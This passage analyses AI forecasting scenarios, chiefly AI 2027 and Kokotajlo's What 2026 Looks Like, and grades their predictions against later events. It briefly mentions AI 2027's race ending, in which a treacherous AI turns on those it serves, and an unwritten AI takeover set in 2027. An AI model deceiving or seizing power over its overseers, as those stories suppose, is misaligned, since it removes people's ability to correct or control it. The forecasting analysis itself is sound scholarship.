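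The coding forecast has a further weakness. It relies on the *time horizon*, a measure devised by the research group METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, counted in the time a skilled person would need for them. In one version of the forecast, the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

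4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total time stays below 45 months however many doublings are needed, so in this version AI can handle tasks of any length in under four years, whatever length it starts from. Going from 15-minute tasks to tasks of ten working years takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. An AI that began at 15 seconds would need six more doublings, but they would add less than four months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, those six would add more than two years.

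So what AI can do today hardly affects the predicted date, which depends largely on the assumed 10 per cent. Lifland gives two reasons for the curve's general shape. An AI that was better than people at everything would succeed at tasks of any length, so the curve must eventually reach an infinite horizon. He also thinks that someone who can carry out a hundred-year project needs few new skills for a five-hundred-year one. Neither argument establishes the figure of 10 per cent, and he told AXRP that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape is among the method's biggest limitations. His forecast also gave equal weight to a curve with constant doubling times.

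Lifland also acknowledged that the critic titotal had found real faults in the model, which the team then corrected. In July 2025 the team pushed its median for the coding date back by a year and a half. But Lifland rejected titotal's broader view that such forecasting has little value, and said the two issues are separate. A faulty curve makes the date unreliable, but much of the plot could still unfold in 2030 or 2035, with more time for safety research and a different president.

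### Reading it as science fiction

Marcus praised *AI 2027* as a thriller and regretted that people took it for science. Its race ending retells the old story of a treacherous adviser who makes the king rich and then kills him, and its slowdown ending retells the one about a genie that keeps obeying its master. A familiar plot is poor evidence that a story is false, as Ginzburg's example of the two survivors of Belzec shows. But readers of science fiction are used to asking which premise is essential to a story, and that is a good question to ask about a forecast.

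The slowdown ending depends on the premise that researchers can make a superintelligence safe in a few months, which the team acknowledges is optimistic. They tried for some time to write a happy ending in which people took much longer to solve the problem, but according to Lifland, they could not find a believable way for governments to allow the delay.

This supports the team's main defence of writing in such detail. A reasonable-sounding plan such as "We will slow down if the AI looks dangerous" can leave out what the Chinese government does in the second month, and a dated story makes that gap much harder to overlook. The team's failure to imagine a solution does not prove that none exists. In 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI progress and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. They reached that outcome by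 having the American government act as they hoped it would, whereas in *AI 2027* they had tried to predict what it would do.

Detail also gives experts something definite to dispute. AI 2027 describes how China could steal Agent-2 by copying about 4 per cent of it from each of 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid a noticeable jump in network traffic. A security engineer can say whether that would work, but could do little with the statement that China might steal a model. Specific claims also let people check later who was right, as they have begun to do with Kokotajlo's earlier scenario.

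### Testing plans against several futures

The AI Futures Project has challenged anyone proposing an AI policy to test it against a scenario. One test is whether the plan works only if some major actor behaves very differently from what its incentives suggest. If so, that counts against the plan, although its supporters may be able to argue that the actor will behave that way.

Suppose someone proposes that a company should stop for six months whenever its AI appears to be deceiving it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's Chinese rival is two months behind, so OpenBrain would lose its lead well before the six months ended. Opponents of a pause make this argument to the committee. The proposal therefore needs something more, perhaps a treaty and a way to verify it. But if the rival were a year behind, OpenBrain could pause for six months and keep its lead without these additions. A single scenario tests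 a plan against one set of circumstances, which its authors chose for other reasons.

The obvious remedy is to write several scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five in 2025 as *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. In one, AI progress reaches a plateau. *AI 2027* includes no such branch for sceptics. Lifland had hoped other people would write rival scenarios, and the team offered prizes for them, but he was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

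Readers given five scenarios may start to treat each as having a one-in-five chance, or may overestimate their combined probability, as Tetlock's experts did for Canada. A set of scenarios is more useful for finding policies that would help in most of them than for judging how likely each one is. For example, better protection of AI models against theft would be valuable in an AI race and probably still worth having if progress stalled.

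Agreement between scenarios is evidence only if the scenarios could have disagreed. In both endings of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives by April 2028, but the endings share the first two and a half years of the story and the same forecasts of how fast AI improves, so their agreement adds no independent evidence for an early date.

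## What 2026 Looks Like: comparing a written future with events

Daniel Kokotajlo had written about the future as if it were history once before *AI 2027*. In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he posted *What 2026 looks like*, an account of artificial intelligence from 2022 to 2026 (Kokotajlo, 2021). He worked forward one year at a time, as the *AI 2027* team later did, and treated each finished entry as true when he wrote the next. The five years the account covers are now almost over, so readers can compare the whole story with what happened.

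The table below compares eight claims from *What 2026 Looks Like* with events. Much of the evidence comes from Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview in which Kokotajlo went through the post year by year. The table also draws on Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, for the latest events.

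| Year in the post | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Revenue is "high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so" | OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion at the end of 2023, according to Collier, while training a leading model cost $100 million or more | Right |
| 2024 | The chip shortage "starts to finally let up" | The shortage got worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory | Wrong |
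| 2025 | "What's cool is making them run longer" before they answer | OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering, in September 2024, and rivals soon followed | Right |
| 2025 | AIs play the board game Diplomacy "as well as human experts" | Meta's program Cicero did so in late 2022, against people who did not know it was a program | Three years too late |
| 2026 | "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned" | Claude Code, a coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by April 2026, as Kokotajlo and colleagues report | Right |
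| 2026 | A chatbot friend can "play some set of video games online with you" | AI companies built their assistants mainly for work | Wrong |
| 2026 | The internet is "divided into territories" with rival censorship and propaganda | Small partisan networks exist, but left and right still share X, formerly Twitter | Wrong |
| 2026 | New AI products "haven't accelerated world GDP growth yet" | Todd saw no large effect on GDP by October 2026 | Right |

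The prediction about games was wrong partly for commercial reasons. Models can finish some games, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) records that Claude Opus 4.7 completed *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, after months of play. But Kokotajlo told Collier that having a model process moving images is expensive, and that playing *Minecraft* with users would bring in little extra revenue. He thought he should have done more arithmetic on the business side.

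### Scoring the two scenarios

In February 2025, Jonny Spicer published an outside check, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. He picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 fully right, nine partly right or unclear, and seven wrong. Predictions for later years were less accurate, with seven of nine fully right for 2022 but only seven of sixteen for 2024. Predictions about technology seemed to him more accurate than those about society.

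Spicer spent about an hour on the scoring and mostly followed his intuition. He also rated how difficult each prediction had been. Without those ratings, "The hype is building" would count as much as a numerical prediction. One of the predictions that most impressed him was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A reader pointed out that Grok-2, a model trained that year, had used about 3 × 10²⁵.

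Another claim that impressed him was that companies would not train anything "substantially bigger" in 2024 than in 2023. Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models. The two graders may have disagreed only about how much bigger counts as "substantially".

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) instead asked how fast the world was moving along the path described in their later scenario, *AI 2027*. In the scenario, for instance, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so by this measure the world was moving at about a third of the scenario's speed.

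| *AI 2027*'s prediction | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals in late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
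| China's government brings its companies' AI research together | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged across categories of prediction and put the overall pace of progress at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions gave 75 per cent, but they thought this gave too much weight to computing power, the subject of seven predictions. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had by then dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so faster progress may not account for all of the increase. They judged the entry for early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the next one, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss.

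The authors' expected dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. One of these dates is for an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, and then to November 2027 in August. Lifland's August median was January 2030.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought an AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If METR is right, this speed-up from AI came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, even the team's most aggressive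 forecast had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

In a comparison covering 18 months of forecasts, Todd found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, but it looks good beside forecasts that were much too slow. Todd counts it among the most accurate, but that judgement relies on its authors' own figure of 70–90 per cent, so it does not independently confirm their grading.

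Forecasters also overestimated progress on some questions. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best models reached 81 per cent.

### The right event by the wrong route

Louis Mink held that a narrative has more meaning than its sentences taken one at a time, but these gradings mostly assess individual sentences. A story also contains causal links, and some of those in Kokotajlo's did not hold even where the events they were supposed to produce occurred.

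In the post, developers create capable agents by combining language models with the older kind of AI that learns to play games. They train the combination on Diplomacy, and the same technology then makes assistants useful for work. Agents arrived at about the predicted time, but Kokotajlo told Collier that his account of how they would arrive "was totally wrong". Companies instead trained models on coding, mathematics and web research. A grader could still mark the prediction about agents correct, even though someone who relied on the story to decide which research to follow would have picked the wrong laboratories.

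The chip prediction is a similar case. The entry for 2026 reads, "We're in a new chip shortage." There is a shortage, but it is the old one, which never ended. In the post, manufacturers catch up with demand in 2024 and then fall behind again.

METR's estimate is uncertain evidence for the most important link in *AI 2027*, that AI speeds up its own improvement by helping with AI research. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate also had no comparison group, so the share it attributes to AI depends on a guess about how fast researchers would have worked without it. METR tested an earlier part of the link in a randomised trial, which did have a comparison group, and found that open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. The tools have improved a great deal since, so both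 findings can be right.

### An ending that nobody has tested

Kokotajlo meant to continue the story past 2026 but stopped because he found an AI takeover difficult and confusing to write about. In a later note to *What 2026 looks like*, he explained that his unfinished draft had the takeover happening in 2027. He had noticed that many readers who thought such things were at least twenty years away found the published part "about right", and he thought they had not seen where it was heading.

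Those readers and Kokotajlo accepted the same sentences about 2022 to 2026 but gave them different plots. The readers saw chatbots becoming popular and useful, as many products do, while Kokotajlo saw the approach to a catastrophe. Spicer's 19 correct predictions support both plots equally. Events could still count against Kokotajlo's plot, because he gave it a date, but even a perfect score for the years up to 2026 would not show that he was right about what came next.

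The pace figures for *AI 2027* have a related weakness. Saying that the world is moving at 75 per cent of a scenario's speed assumes that it is following the scenario's path. If China's government never brings the country's AI research together, the scenario is wrong on that point, and no percentage describes the error. Lifland and Kokotajlo allow for this by first asking whether events are departing from the scenario, but they answer by judgement, and the pace figures don't include the answer.

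Scoring sentences also does not penalize a forecaster for what the story leaves out. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics and seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem. The post's entry for 2026 does not mention mathematics. In the terms that Risi and Sharma used for diplomatic cables, Spicer measured something like precision, the share of the story's claims that came true. Nobody has measured its recall, the share of important developments that it included. A researcher could measure it by asking people who had not read the post to list the main events in AI since 2022, then counting how many of those events the post included.

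### Generous readings and forgotten failures

Hindsight affects grading as well as history, because a grader who knows the outcome can, perhaps without noticing, read a vague claim in a way that makes it true. In the post, Mormons create a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email, social network and payment system. Commenting on Spicer's evaluation, Kokotajlo wrote that this "totally didn't happen", but added that Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had created Truth Social, so perhaps things were "basically on track". The prediction came true if it meant that people would start networks to suit their politics, but not if it meant that AI-driven censorship would split the internet into separate systems. To his credit, Kokotajlo also pointed out that many people on the left still used Twitter, and he later told Collier that the prediction had failed.

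Numbers reduce this freedom but do not remove it. Lifland and Kokotajlo had published a graph of how AI's time horizon on coding tasks would grow, and later found an error in it. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve they originally showed, but 1.04 times as fast as a central curve from their model. They reported both figures, but a grader could have justified whichever verdict they preferred. In August the team's largest error concerned how much the public cared about AI, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. The survey they used may well have been a poor one, but they had less reason to look for faults in measures that matched their predictions.

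One remedy is to state in advance what evidence would reverse a verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for each of its verdicts on another well-known forecast, a 2024 essay that expected artificial general intelligence by 2027. The scorecard judges three of the essay's major predictions on track and one clearly wrong, and leaves the other four open or ungraded.

Another difficulty is that people remember the scenarios that succeeded. Suppose fifty people each write a detailed future, and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo did purely by luck. The chance that at least one of them will is

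1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Readers who later hear only about that one will think its author remarkably far-sighted. People may also remember the forecast as more accurate than it was. Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right". He immediately listed exceptions, but the compliment is easier to remember than the score of 19 out of 35.

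Anyone who chooses which forecasts to count can get almost any result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. By August it had settled five, and only one had come true. The annual State of AI Report avoids this problem by grading every prediction it makes. It counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. However, the report grades itself, and its success rate can't be compared directly with Kokotajlo's because its predictions look only a year ahead and may have been harder or easier.

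Selection bias is less of a concern for *AI 2027* than for the earlier post, because people were already watching Kokotajlo when it appeared and did not pick it out afterwards for having done well. If his first success had only a 5 per cent chance of happening by luck, a second lucky success would be unlikely. The comparison is imperfect because he had co-authors this time and the entries graded so far were forecasts of less than two years.

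### Rivals over the same years

In the original post, Kokotajlo said he expected events to depart from his story quickly, and he asked anyone who held this against him to produce a story of their own from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. This is a fair test for critics who claim to be better storytellers, but not for those who say nobody can forecast in such detail, since they would have had good reason not to write such a story.

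Several rival forecasts now exist for 2027. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will not outperform most coders or AI researchers, or greatly speed up software projects. Before the year begins, someone who did not know the authors could turn these claims and those in *AI 2027* into questions with fixed criteria, and include a simple continuation of existing trends as a third forecast. Difficult claims should count for more than easy ones.

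The test should also score what forecasters believed, which may differ from what they wrote in a story. Lifland, commenting on that rival forecast, said that *AI 2027* had been roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast. Progress at three-quarters of the scenario's pace is therefore no surprise to him, even though it is slower than the story. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had made such scoring easier by giving a range. In January she predicted that the best AI would have a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March, an estimate of about 12 hours for a new model had already convinced her that her forecast was too low.

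Testing the causal links in a written future requires conditional questions. For *AI 2027*, a forecaster could estimate how likely China is to steal a leading American model if its government centralizes AI research, and how likely if it does not. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and asks whether they can do the same on conditional ones. Only the estimate whose condition occurs can be scored, so a useful test would need a great many questions. Even accurate estimates might not show causation, because rising tension between the two governments could lead to both the centralization and the theft.
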